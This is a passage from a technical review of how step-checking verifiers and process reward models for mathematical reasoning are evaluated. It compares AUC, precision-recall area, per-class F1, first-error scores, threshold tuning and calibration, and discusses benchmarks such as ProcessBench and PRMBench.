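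Whether to use pooled AUC or the average within-problem AUC should depend on how the scores will be used. If one threshold has to serve all problems, pooled AUC is the right measure, and the 0.75 for problems A and B reflects a real weakness, because any threshold that rejects A's invalid step also rejects both of B's valid steps. If the scores only choose between candidates for the same problem, the average within-problem AUC is right, because the offset between problems doesn't affect those choices. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) introduced a within-question measure because its method uses confidence to weight votes among answers to one question. Reporting both is better still, since a high within-problem AUC with a low pooled one suggests that the scores are informative but need a separate offset or threshold for each problem.

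When AUC is computed for each problem's steps and then averaged, a problem whose steps are all valid has no AUC, because it has no invalid step to compare with the valid ones. Zhou and colleagues exclude such single-class questions and weight the rest equally. Averaging by solution on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench would exclude the 193 of 400 solutions that have no errors, so a verifier could raise a false alarm on every one of them without affecting the average.

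The second weakness is that a step's position can predict its label. If every step after the first error is labeled invalid or left out, the valid steps of a solution always come before the invalid ones. A baseline that ignores the text and gives each step a lower score than the one before then has a within-solution AUC of exactly 1. Researchers who use such labels should therefore compare their models with this baseline. Bulut recommends a similar control for pooled AUC, a baseline that scores steps from the question alone. Comparing alternative steps that follow the same prefix avoids both problems, because the candidates share a question and a position.

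### Error bars

Steps from the same solution tend to be correlated because they share a problem, an author and often a misunderstanding. A formula that treats 8,000 steps as independent therefore gives error bars that are too narrow. For a simple average over steps, with 8.6 steps per solution and a correlation of 0.2 between steps in the same solution, the correct interval would be about 1.6 times as wide as the one from that formula (the square root of 1 + 7.6 × 0.2).

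The usual remedy is to resample whole problems. The researcher draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the steps of each, recomputes the AUC, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two reward models, the researcher should score both on the same draws and compute the interval for the difference between their AUCs. Bulut used intervals clustered by problem to test whether signals from early in a solution improve on a baseline that uses only the question. AUC rose by 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167, so the data are compatible with a small loss as well as a substantial gain.

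Lee and colleagues found only small differences in AUC. Their four models' AUCs span 0.009, and the published table has no error bars. If each of the 1,000 solutions counted as about one independent valid step, and each of the 594 flawed ones as about one independent invalid step, a standard approximation would give a confidence interval of roughly ±0.025 around an AUC of 0.76. The interval for a difference would be narrower because all the models scored the same solutions, but 0.765 against 0.759 is still weak evidence that one set of labels is better.

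### When false alarms are expensive

AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including rates nobody would accept. For example, suppose two scorers are tested on 1,000 steps, 90 of them invalid. Scorer X ranks half of the invalid steps below all the valid ones and scatters the other half randomly among them. Scorer Y spreads all the invalid steps evenly through the lower half of the valid ones. Both have an AUC of about 0.75, but only X can catch 45 invalid steps without flagging any valid ones.

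| | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recall at a 5% false-alarm rate | 53% | 10% |
| Precision at that point | 51% | 17% |
| Recall at a 50% false-alarm rate | 75% | 100% |
| Precision-recall area | 0.59 | 0.17 |

X is the better choice for a teacher who has time to read only a few dozen flagged steps, while Y is better for someone who must not miss an error and has time to recheck half of the valid steps.

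One way to capture the difference is to focus on the left end of the curve, where false alarms are few. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe two such measures from biology. ROC50 counts the true positives found before the fiftieth false positive. The concentrated ROC curve stretches the left end of the horizontal axis. In one version, false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.5 take up 97% of the width.

The more common alternative is the precision-recall area, in the last row of the table. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with invalid steps as the class to be found. A simple way to estimate it is to flag steps from the lowest score upwards and average the precision at each invalid step. In the cosine solution, the only invalid step is the second to be flagged, so the area is 1/2.

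For random scores, the expected precision equals the prevalence at every threshold, so the chance level of the area is also the prevalence. This is 1/5 in the cosine solution. For Omni-MATH it would be about 0.09 if the steps after the first error count as valid and, by the earlier estimate, about 0.51 if they count as invalid. An area of 0.40 would be far above chance in the first case and below chance in the second. Comparing areas across benchmarks, or across labelling rules on one benchmark, therefore requires knowing the prevalence.

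The area also depends on which class is the one to be found, while AUC is the same either way. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, report it both for correct and for wrong predictions. They study multiple-choice questions, where they measure how probable the model's eventual answer already was after each reasoning step. On Belebele, a reading test on which Qwen2.5-7B answered 90% of questions correctly, three of the methods compare as follows:

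| Method | AUC | Area, correct answers | Area, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Share of steps that already favour the final answer | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the final answer, later steps weighted more | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The area of 0.91 for correct answers is barely above chance. Because its chance level is so high, this area is of little help for finding rare errors. The last two methods swap ranks depending on whether they are compared by AUC or by the area for wrong answers.

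### The dispute over rare classes

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that precision-recall plots are more informative than ROC plots when the class of interest is rare. In their simplest example, a classifier sees 20 cases, finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. With ten positives and ten negatives, its precision is 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, its precision is 0.33, but its point on the ROC curve is the same because recall and the false-alarm rate haven't changed. A reader who sees only the ROC curve is likely to overestimate how many of the flags are right.

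Many researchers have drawn a broader conclusion, that the precision-recall area is generally the better measure for comparing models when classes are unbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this claim. Their first theorem puts the two areas in the same form. For step checking, let t be the score of a randomly chosen invalid step, and set the threshold so that this step is just flagged. Then

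- AUC = 1 − average of [false-alarm rate at t]
- precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [false-alarm rate at t ÷ share of all steps flagged at t]

In the cosine solution, t is 0.41, the false-alarm rate is 1/4 and the share flagged is 2/5. The formulas give 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and 1 − 4/5 × 5/8 = 0.5, as before. They differ only in the fixed prevalence and the division by the share flagged. This division makes a false alarm count for more when the verifier has flagged few steps so far.

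A second theorem describes what happens when a model corrects one mistake, meaning a valid step flagged immediately before an invalid one. Take four steps in the order valid, invalid, valid, invalid, from most to least suspicious:

| Order of flagging | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| valid, invalid, valid, invalid | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| First pair corrected: invalid, valid, valid, invalid | 0.50 | 0.75 |
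| Second pair corrected: valid, invalid, invalid, valid | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Correcting either ranking error raises AUC by the same amount, but correcting the one at the top of the list raises the area under the precision-recall curve three times as much. Whether this emphasis on the top is desirable depends on how harmful false alarms are relative to misses, not only on how rare one class is.

McDermott and colleagues also show that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. They simulated two groups, with positives at 5% in one and 1% in the other. Choosing changes by this area improved the ranking mainly in the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking in the second group worse. Their tests on real data gave mixed results where positives were about equally common in both groups. In step checking, the groups could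 be types of problem, so a developer who selects reward models by precision-recall area on a mixed test set may end up with one that works better where errors are frequent than where they are rare.

The broader claim is nonetheless widespread. In an automated search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't contain it.

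The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are mostly concerned with what readers learn about a finished classifier from a plot, and McDermott and colleagues with which single number to use when choosing between models. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when the eventual use is unknown or misses are serious, and the area under the precision-recall curve when false alarms are serious and fairness between groups is not a concern. They accept that a high AUC can mislead readers about how well a model would work.

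When a human expert reviews the steps a verifier flags, the area under the precision-recall curve for invalid steps is more useful than AUC, because the expert spends time on every false alarm. AUC, or recall at a high false-alarm rate, is a better guide for a first filter that passes suspicious steps to a slower, more reliable checker. Errors the filter misses are never caught, whereas a false alarm only adds some computation.

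## Per-class F1: what happens at a chosen threshold

AUC compares scores without a threshold, but a verifier has to label each step valid or invalid. Any threshold sorts the tested steps into true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, and F1 combines these counts into one number for each class.

### Two F1 scores from the same counts

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the smaller of the two. In counts, the two per-class scores are

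- invalid-class F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)
- valid-class F1 = 2 × true negatives ÷ (2 × true negatives + false alarms + misses)

At a threshold of 0.5, the invented scores for the cosine solution give one hit, one false alarm, no misses and three true negatives. The invalid-class F1 is 2/3 (0.67) and the valid-class F1 is 6/7 (0.86). Both formulas include the same mistakes in the denominator and differ only in which correct verdicts they count. When nearly all steps are valid, there are so many true negatives that mistakes have little effect on the valid-class F1.

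Suppose a verifier catches 80% of invalid steps and wrongly flags 10% of valid ones, and a researcher tests it on three sets of 1,000 steps.

| Invalid steps | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision on invalid steps | Invalid-class F1 | Valid-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 150 | 120 | 30 | 85 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.94 |

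The verifier has not changed. As invalid steps become rarer, there are fewer errors to catch and more valid steps to flag by mistake. The general formula is

precision = recall × prevalence ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)).

To keep a precision of 0.89 with only 50 invalid steps, the verifier could wrongly flag at most 5 of the 950 valid steps, or about 0.5% instead of 10%.

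The middle row is close to ProcessBench without the steps after the first error. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested step scores on 16,548 ProcessBench steps. The benchmark has 2,221 flawed solutions with one first error each, so the prevalence of errors is about 13%.

An invalid-class F1 is hard to interpret without the prevalence of invalid steps, partly because a trivial verifier's score also depends on it. A verifier that flags every step has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, so its F1 is 2 × prevalence ÷ (1 + prevalence). On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, that is about 0.17 if steps after the first error count as valid and about 0.68 if they count as invalid.

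### Averages and the verifier that accepts everything

Several measures combine the two classes:

- Macro F1 is the plain average of the two per-class scores.
- Weighted F1 weights each class's score by its share of the steps.
- Micro F1 adds up the counts of both classes before applying the formula. With two classes, every mistake is a false alarm for one class and a miss for the other, so micro F1 equals ordinary accuracy.
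- Balanced accuracy, as before, averages the shares of invalid steps flagged and valid steps accepted.
- The Matthews correlation is the correlation between verdicts and labels when both take the values 0 and 1. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the labels.

With h hits, m misses, f false alarms and t true negatives, the Matthews correlation is (h × t − f × m) ÷ √((h + f)(h + m)(t + f)(t + m)). The next table gives all the measures for the same verifier and for one that accepts every step.

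| Measure | 500 invalid | 150 invalid | 50 invalid | Accepts everything, 50 invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid-class F1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Valid-class F1 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Micro F1 (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0 |

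With 50 invalid steps, the verifier that never finds an error beats the one that finds 80% of them on valid-class F1, weighted F1 and accuracy. These three measures are poor guides when errors are rare. (For the verifier that accepts everything, precision on invalid steps and the Matthews correlation are both 0 divided by 0, which most software reports as 0. Its AUC is 0.5, because all pairs are ties.)

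Macro F1 ranks the two verifiers correctly, but the useless one still gets 0.49. A macro F1 just below 0.5 on a test set with rare errors may therefore mean that a verifier flags almost nothing. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85 throughout, which makes it suitable for comparing test sets with different prevalences. For the same reason, it doesn't show that seven in ten flags are wrong when only 50 steps are invalid. The Matthews correlation falls as false alarms come to outnumber hits, and it treats both classes alike, but few readers can translate a value of 0.45 into an expected number of wasted checks. Precision and recall on invalid steps are easier for a person reviewing the flags to use than any of the averages.

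### Three quantities with the same name

Papers on step checking publish at least three different quantities as "F1". They are the invalid-class F1, the macro F1 and ProcessBench's first-error score. If A is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier's first flag falls exactly on the first error, and B is the share of flawless solutions in which it flags nothing, then

first-error score = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B).

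This score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies on whole solutions, so it does not include precision. A verifier that accepts everything has A = 0 and a score of 0. Some verifiers come close to this in practice. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) tested process reward models on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. One model trained on PRM800K accepted every error-free solution in the main test set but located only 0.8% of the first errors. Its first-error score was 1.6 out of 100, whereas a plain average of the two accuracies would have been 50.4.

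Verifiers with the same numbers of step-level hits and false alarms can have very different first-error scores. Suppose the 1,000 steps come from 100 ten-step solutions, of which 50 are flawless and 50 contain one invalid step. The verifier has 40 hits and 95 false alarms, so its invalid-class F1 is 0.43 and its macro F1 is 0.69, wherever the false alarms fall.

- If all 95 false alarms fall in ten of the flawless solutions, the verifier passes the other 40 and locates 40 of the 50 errors. A and B are both 0.8, and the first-error score is 0.80.
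- If each of the 50 flawless solutions contains at least one false alarm, the verifier passes none of them. B is 0, and so is the first-error score.

Published results also disagree. Pisano and Navigli give scores for two process reward models on two benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench:

| Model | Invalid-class F1 (PRMBench) | Average of both classes (PRMBench) | First-error score (ProcessBench) |
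|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 40.9 | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.4 | 65.5 | 73.5 |

Skywork's model is slightly ahead on the first measure, slightly behind on the second and 31 points behind on the third. The benchmarks contain different solutions, so the formulas explain only part of the gap, but the shared label "F1" could easily mislead readers. The paper's main text describes the PRMBench figures as averages of a score on flawed solutions and a score on flawless ones, while the appendix defines them as scores on valid and invalid steps.

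The words "positive" and "negative" cause similar confusion. Pisano and Navigli's "positive F1" is the score for valid steps, and some papers call accuracy on flawless solutions the "true positive rate". Here, a positive is a step flagged as wrong.

### How false alarms add up over a solution

A verifier with a low false-alarm rate on single steps can still reject many flawless solutions, because a solution passes only if the verifier accepts every step. If the false-alarm rate is f and false alarms on different steps are independent, a flawless solution of n steps passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

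| False-alarm rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and these errors are independent, it rejects about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions. Independence is a strong assumption, because a verifier that interprets a problem incorrectly may flag several steps in the same solution. Without that assumption, the verifier could reject as few as 5% of these solutions, if it flags every step in the ones it rejects, or as many as 50%, if it never flags more than one step per solution.

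False alarms also make it harder to locate real errors. In first-error scoring, an error counts as located only if the verifier accepts every step before it. A verifier with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a 58% chance (0.9³ × 0.8) of locating an error in the fourth step. It passes 35% of flawless ten-step solutions, so its first-error score is about 0.44, although its balanced accuracy on single steps is 0.85. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise the score to about 0.64 with recall unchanged.

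Longer solutions can thus lower a verifier's results even if it judges each step equally well, but this explains only part of the decline that Zheng and colleagues observed on harder problems. Skywork-PRM-7B passed 82.9% of flawless GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, and 31.9% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7. If false alarms are independent across steps, the GSM8K result corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 3.6% per step. At that rate, about 73% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions would have passed. The actual 31.9% corresponds to a rate of about 12%. The researchers chose the threshold on GSM8K and used it for both sets.

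### Choosing a threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is a natural default if the step score is the probability that the step is valid. It needs no extra data and can't inflate the result, but it can make a verifier look worse than it is if the scores are shifted. It is arbitrary for scores from preference training, which have no natural zero.

Even when probabilities are well calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 usually doesn't give the highest F1. F1 for the invalid class equals 2 × hits ÷ (steps flagged + invalid steps). Flagging one more step that is invalid with probability p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if 2p is greater than the current F1. The verifier therefore maximizes F1 by flagging each step whose probability of being invalid exceeds half the highest F1 it can reach. If that maximum is 0.68, the cutoff is 0.34, which corresponds to a step score of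 0.66.

This rule implies a judgement about the relative harm of misses and false alarms that the researcher may not have intended. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag a step when p exceeds 1/(1 + c). A cutoff of 0.34 corresponds to a c of about 1.9. If errors are rarer and the best F1 is 0.43, the cutoff falls to about 0.22 and c rises to about 3.7, although missing an error is just as bad as before. A developer who knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm should use that ratio to set the threshold instead of maximising F1.

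Most researchers tune the threshold on labelled solutions, and the choice of solutions affects how far a reader can trust the result. Zheng and colleagues tested both a threshold tuned on GSM8K and the best threshold for each part of the benchmark. For Skywork-PRM-7B, switching to the best threshold raised the first-error score from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH, from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. They correctly present the higher figures as an upper bound, since each threshold was fitted to the same labels used to score it. On OlympiadBench, the new threshold raised the share of flawless solutions that passed from 31.9% to 48.1%, and accuracy on flawed solutions from 17.9% to 18.9%. Accuracy on flawed solutions probably rose because the verifier raised fewer false alarms before reaching the real error.

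Tuning on GSM8K has a smaller flaw of the same kind. The GSM8K score, which makes up a quarter of the published average, is computed on the same solutions used to choose the threshold. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead tunes the threshold for several models on the MATH part. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses GSM8K to choose both the threshold and the way of computing a step score, such as whether to transform the rewards before taking the difference between one step and the next. Each extra choice makes it easier to fit the solutions used for tuning.

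Tuning thresholds on separate data is cleaner. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols in biology, chooses thresholds that maximise invalid-class F1 on a validation set and keeps them fixed for the test. It reports the AUC and the precision-recall area separately.

| How the researcher sets the threshold | Effect on the published result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 for every model | No inflation, but may understate a model with shifted scores |
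| Best value on one part of the benchmark | Inflates that part and any average that includes it |
| Best value on each part | Inflates every part |
| Best value on separate problems | No inflation, if the test plays no part in the choice |

Tuning the threshold can't make up for a poor ranking of steps. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts label the steps of 300 solutions to engineering problems and tested three process reward models at a threshold of 0.5. The best model had an AUC of 0.825, but three in four of its flags inside solutions with correct answers were false. When the researchers chose the threshold on half of the solutions and tested it on the other half, the F1 for steps fell by 0.006. Inside solutions with correct answers, no threshold reached a precision of 0.80 on the held-out half. The models were trained mainly on mathematics, so they might do better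 on mathematical problems.

### Calibration with a few labels

Calibration converts scores into probabilities before anyone chooses a threshold. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b to labelled examples and replaces each score s with 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × s + b)). If a is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUC.

Agnihotri and Kapoor show how large the effect can be. They took the probability that a language model with 27 billion parameters assigned to a step being correct, and calibrated it with 100 labelled ProcessBench solutions. On held-out solutions, the calibration error fell from 0.211 to 0.015, while the AUC stayed at 0.940. (Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual share of valid steps, after grouping steps with similar probabilities.)

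A model can have a calibration error of 0 without distinguishing valid steps from invalid ones, if it assigns every step the overall share of valid steps as its probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the label, where lower is better. With a prevalence of 13%, this constant prediction scores about 0.116. The uncalibrated judge scored 0.122, slightly worse, even though it ranked steps very well. Calibration lowered its score to 0.058.

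The labels improved verdicts less than they improved probabilities. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main test, which used their own company's model, the average first-error score was 77.0 with no labelled solutions and 77.2 with 100. But the score fell from 85.8 to 81.6 on GSM8K and rose from 70.5 to 73.6 on OlympiadBench, probably because a single cutoff had to work for both easy and hard problems.

Calibration fitted on one mixture of problems can also fail on another, because Platt scaling builds the prevalence of invalid steps in its training examples into its probabilities. If the scores of valid and invalid steps keep the same distributions but the prevalence drops from 15% to 5%, a step given a 50% chance of being invalid has an actual chance of about 23%. Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated model instead overestimated the correctness of whole answers. They fitted the calibration on problems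 of mixed difficulty and applied it to hard ones, where the model's average probability of correctness was 28% but only 17% of answers were correct.

Preference-trained models need calibration more, and Platt scaling's two parameters may not be enough. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, converting its raw score s into a probability with the standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). The model predicted 0.90 where the true share of correct answers was 0.47. Platt scaling can correct such an overall shift, but because it applies the same correction to every problem, it can't remove the offsets between problems that preference training permits.

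### Adjusting the score for uncertainty

A verifier could also treat uncertain scores more cautiously. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained process reward models that give two numbers for each step of a problem with images. One is μ, the expected share of rollouts that reach the correct answer. The other is κ, which is higher when the model is more certain of that share. Together they define a standard deviation, and the adjusted step score subtracts half of it:

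σ = √(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1)), adjusted score = μ − 0.5σ.

Suppose two steps both have μ = 0.6, but κ is 2 for the first and 23 for the second. The first step has a σ of about 0.28 and an adjusted score of 0.46, while the second has a σ of 0.10 and an adjusted score of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier rejects the first step and accepts the second. The adjustment is equivalent to giving each step its own threshold on μ, which is higher when the prediction is more uncertain.

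The idea is sensible, but it barely improved error detection. For each model, Li and colleagues chose the single threshold with the best overall F1 on validation data, then compared the new models with standard ones built on the same four base models. The overall F1 was unchanged for one, rose by 1.2 and 0.7 points for two others, and fell by 0.6 for the fourth. The gains were larger when the models chose among 16 complete solutions. Error detection may have improved so little because σ measures uncertainty about the prefix value, which can be high even for a correct step in a hard problem. Lowering that step's score doesn't help find errors. The results table labels the overall column "micro-F1" and the columns for individual sources "macro-F1". If micro-F1 has its usual meaning, the overall column is accuracy and isn't comparable with the others.

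### Strictness in verifiers that write out their reasoning

A language model that writes a critique needs no threshold, but it can still be too lenient or too harsh. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a verdict under-critical if the verifier accepts every step of a flawed solution, and over-critical if it rejects a step of a flawless one. Strictness is the verifier's general tendency to reject, and changing it trades one kind of mistake for the other, as moving a threshold does.

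The wording of the prompt can change how strict a verifier is. With a basic prompt, the small model Qwen3-1.7B passed 96.4% of flawless GSM8K solutions and located the first error in 17.9% of flawed ones. With a prompt that asked for more criticism, these figures were 76.7% and 22.2%. The first-error score rose from 30.2 to 34.5, even though the verifier lost about 20 points on flawless solutions and gained only 4 on flawed ones. The score rose because it is a harmonic mean, which depends more on the lower of the two accuracies.

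Zhou and colleagues also found a way to adjust strictness by degrees. Their verifiers usually write one paragraph about each step, and the researchers suspected that the model's internal state at the paragraph break already indicates whether it will accept the next step. They collected errors that the same verifier sometimes caught and sometimes accepted, then subtracted the average internal state before a wrong acceptance from the average state before a correct rejection. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector at each paragraph break makes the verifier stricter, and a second vector, built from flawless solutions, makes it more lenient. For Qwen3-8B on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the strict vector removed up to 33.3% of under-critical mistakes, and the lenient vector removed up to 56.5% of over-critical ones.

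The multiple works like a threshold, except that a threshold changes only the verdict, while the added vector also changes the text. In one case, the stricter verifier redid a sum that it had previously copied without checking, and got the correct result. Greater strictness might therefore improve the checking itself, but applying the strict vector everywhere still greatly reduced accuracy on flawless solutions.

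The researchers' full method, VerifySteer, uses a small classifier to estimate from the verifier's internal states whether each solution is correct. It then makes the verifier stricter if the solution looks wrong and more lenient if it looks right. It changes the internal state only at paragraph breaks where that state doesn't already point in the chosen direction. For Qwen3-8B, the average first-error score on ProcessBench rose from 69.9 to 72.3, about the same as a majority vote over four critiques (72.2), with a quarter of the computation. On Pandit and colleagues' benchmark of recent competition problems, the score of FARE-20B, a specialised verifier, rose from 41.5 to 51.1, with gains on both flawed and flawless solutions.

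A single threshold usually doesn't improve both accuracies at once. Part of the gain may come from the classifier's prediction about the whole solution, which helps the first-error score but doesn't show that the verifier is better at judging individual steps.

### What a paper should report

A paper that evaluates a step verifier should state the labelling rule, including how it treats steps after the first error, and the number of valid and invalid steps. It should also give the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and true negatives at the chosen threshold, so that readers can calculate every per-class score and average. Readers can also use recall and the false-alarm rate to estimate precision at a different prevalence, if the steps are similarly difficult.

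If space is short, the two per-class F1 scores and the number of steps are a good substitute for the counts, and much better than a macro F1 alone. With F for the invalid class and G for the valid class, the share of wrong verdicts is

1 ÷ (1 + F ÷ (2 − 2F) + G ÷ (2 − 2G)).

For the verifier tested on 50 invalid steps, F is 0.432 and G is 0.942, which gives an error rate of 10.5%, or 105 mistakes in 1,000 steps. The number of hits is 105 × F ÷ (2 − 2F), or 40, and the other counts follow from the prevalence. Many different sets of counts could produce the same macro F1 of 0.69.

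A first-error score should be reported with the two accuracies it combines. On OlympiadBench, Pisano and Navigli report scores of 50.7 and 52.0 for two models trained on PRM800K with different objectives. The first model passes 87.3% of error-free solutions and locates 35.7% of first errors, while the second passes 56.0% and locates 48.4%. Despite its lower score, the first model is the better choice for a teacher who wants few false alarms.

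The paper should also say how the researchers chose the threshold and on which problems, and give results for a fixed default if one exists. Scores for a verifier that accepts every step and one that flags every step are easy to compute and show how much of a result is due to prevalence. If the researchers tuned the threshold on a small sample, they should choose it again each time they resample problems for error bars. For a preference-trained model, comparing F1 at one shared threshold with F1 at the best threshold for each problem would give an upper limit on how much the offsets between problems lower F1.

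## The benchmarks and how to read their tables

A score of 50 can indicate a fairly good verifier on one step-checking benchmark and guessing on another. The benchmarks differ in where the errors in their solutions come from, who labelled the steps and how the main score is calculated.

Xia and colleagues built MR-MATH, a small test set, and also used MR-GSM8K, which other researchers had assembled from grade-school problems. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, and Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark of the same name by having a language model insert errors into correct solutions. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built VisualProcessBench from solutions to problems with images.

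| Benchmark | Solutions | Source of the errors | Annotators | Invalid share of scored steps | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-MATH | 159 | Two open mathematics models | Undergraduates strong in mathematics | – | Macro F1 and AUC |
| MR-GSM8K | about 2,800 | One open mathematics model | Human annotators | – | Macro F1 and AUC |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 | Twelve open models | Experts with doctoral-level mathematics | about 13% | First-error score |
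| VisualProcessBench | 2,866 | Four models that read images | 13 people with university degrees | 32% | Macro F1 |
| PRMBench | 6,216 | Inserted by GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with a human check of 10% | 16% | Average of the two per-class F1 scores |
| Hard2Verify | 200 | Three frontier models of 2025 | Experts, mostly with graduate training | 42% | Harmonic mean of accuracy on valid and on invalid steps |

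### MR-MATH and MR-GSM8K: equal AUC, unequal F1

MR-MATH has 83 flawed solutions, all with correct final answers, and annotators marked the first error in each. The solutions in MR-GSM8K come from the model MetaMath-7B. Half of the problems in MR-GSM8K are ordinary GSM8K problems. The other half are reversed, so the solver is given the original answer and must find one of the original inputs.

Xia and colleagues trained their step checker, ReasonEval, on several base models. These are some of the step-level results:

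| Base model of ReasonEval | Test set | AUC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | MR-MATH | 90.5 | 76.6 |
| Abel-7B-002 | MR-MATH | 90.5 | 70.4 |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | MR-MATH | 89.5 | 73.9 |
| Llemma-34B | MR-GSM8K, ordinary problems | 86.8 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MR-GSM8K, ordinary problems | 86.1 | 62.9 |

The first two evaluators, Llemma-7B and Abel, rank steps equally well overall, but Llemma-7B gives better verdicts at the thresholds used. Abel's threshold may be badly placed, or its ROC curve may have the same area but a different shape, with worse performance around the threshold. An AUC and one F1 score can't distinguish these cases. F1 at a threshold tuned on separate problems would help, because Abel's F1 would rise sharply if only the threshold were wrong.

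With 83 errors, a recall near 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points, so the gap on MR-MATH could be partly due to chance. The gap is wider in the last two rows, which are based on about 1,400 solutions and differ by almost 11 points in macro F1 but only 0.7 in AUC.

Whether Llemma-7B or Abel does better also depends on the task. Abel scores higher at deciding whether a whole solution contains an error, with a macro F1 of 77.3 against 74.7 and an AUC of 86.2 against 84.3.

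The reversed problems test whether a checker works on unfamiliar questions. Math-Shepherd's training data included labelled solutions to GSM8K problems, and its step-level AUC fell from 88.5 on ordinary problems to 77.9 on reversed ones. The WizardMath-7B-V1.1 version of ReasonEval, which had no such training data, fell only from 91.4 to 90.5.

### ProcessBench: how good are the labels?

Zheng and colleagues required their annotators to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. The annotators still hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, which slowed them down and lowered the quality of their labels, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

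Each label needed three matching votes, so the published agreement rates allow a rough estimate, which is not in the paper, of how an average annotator would score on the benchmark. If the first three annotators agreed, all of them gave the final label. If the researchers had to bring in a fourth, three of the four did, and if they needed a fifth, three of the five did. For flawed Omni-MATH solutions, these cases make up 47.8%, 25.6% and 26.6% of the total. The average annotator therefore gave the final label in

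0.478 + 0.256 × 3/4 + 0.266 × 3/5 ≈ 83%

of cases. For flawless solutions the figure is 94%, and the harmonic mean of the two is 88. The next table compares such estimates with two verifiers. One is o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The other is a process reward model of 14 billion parameters from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*.

| Part | Average annotator (estimate) | o1-mini | GPRM-14B |
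|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94 | 93.2 | 74.7 |
| MATH | 92 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 90 | 87.2 | 73.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 88 | 82.4 | 75.3 |

The estimate overstates the annotators' accuracy, because their own votes decided the labels and the researchers had already removed the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. Even so, o1-mini is within six points of it on every part. A verifier could score higher than the average annotator, since three people who agree are more reliable than one. But at scores above about 90, a difference between two verifiers may be due as much to doubtful labels as to the verifiers themselves.

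Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on Olympiad-level problems. Missed errors are probably most common in solutions with correct answers, because the final answer gives no sign of them. When annotators found no error in a solution with a wrong answer, the researchers could tell that one had been missed and discarded the solution, which happened in under 1% of cases.

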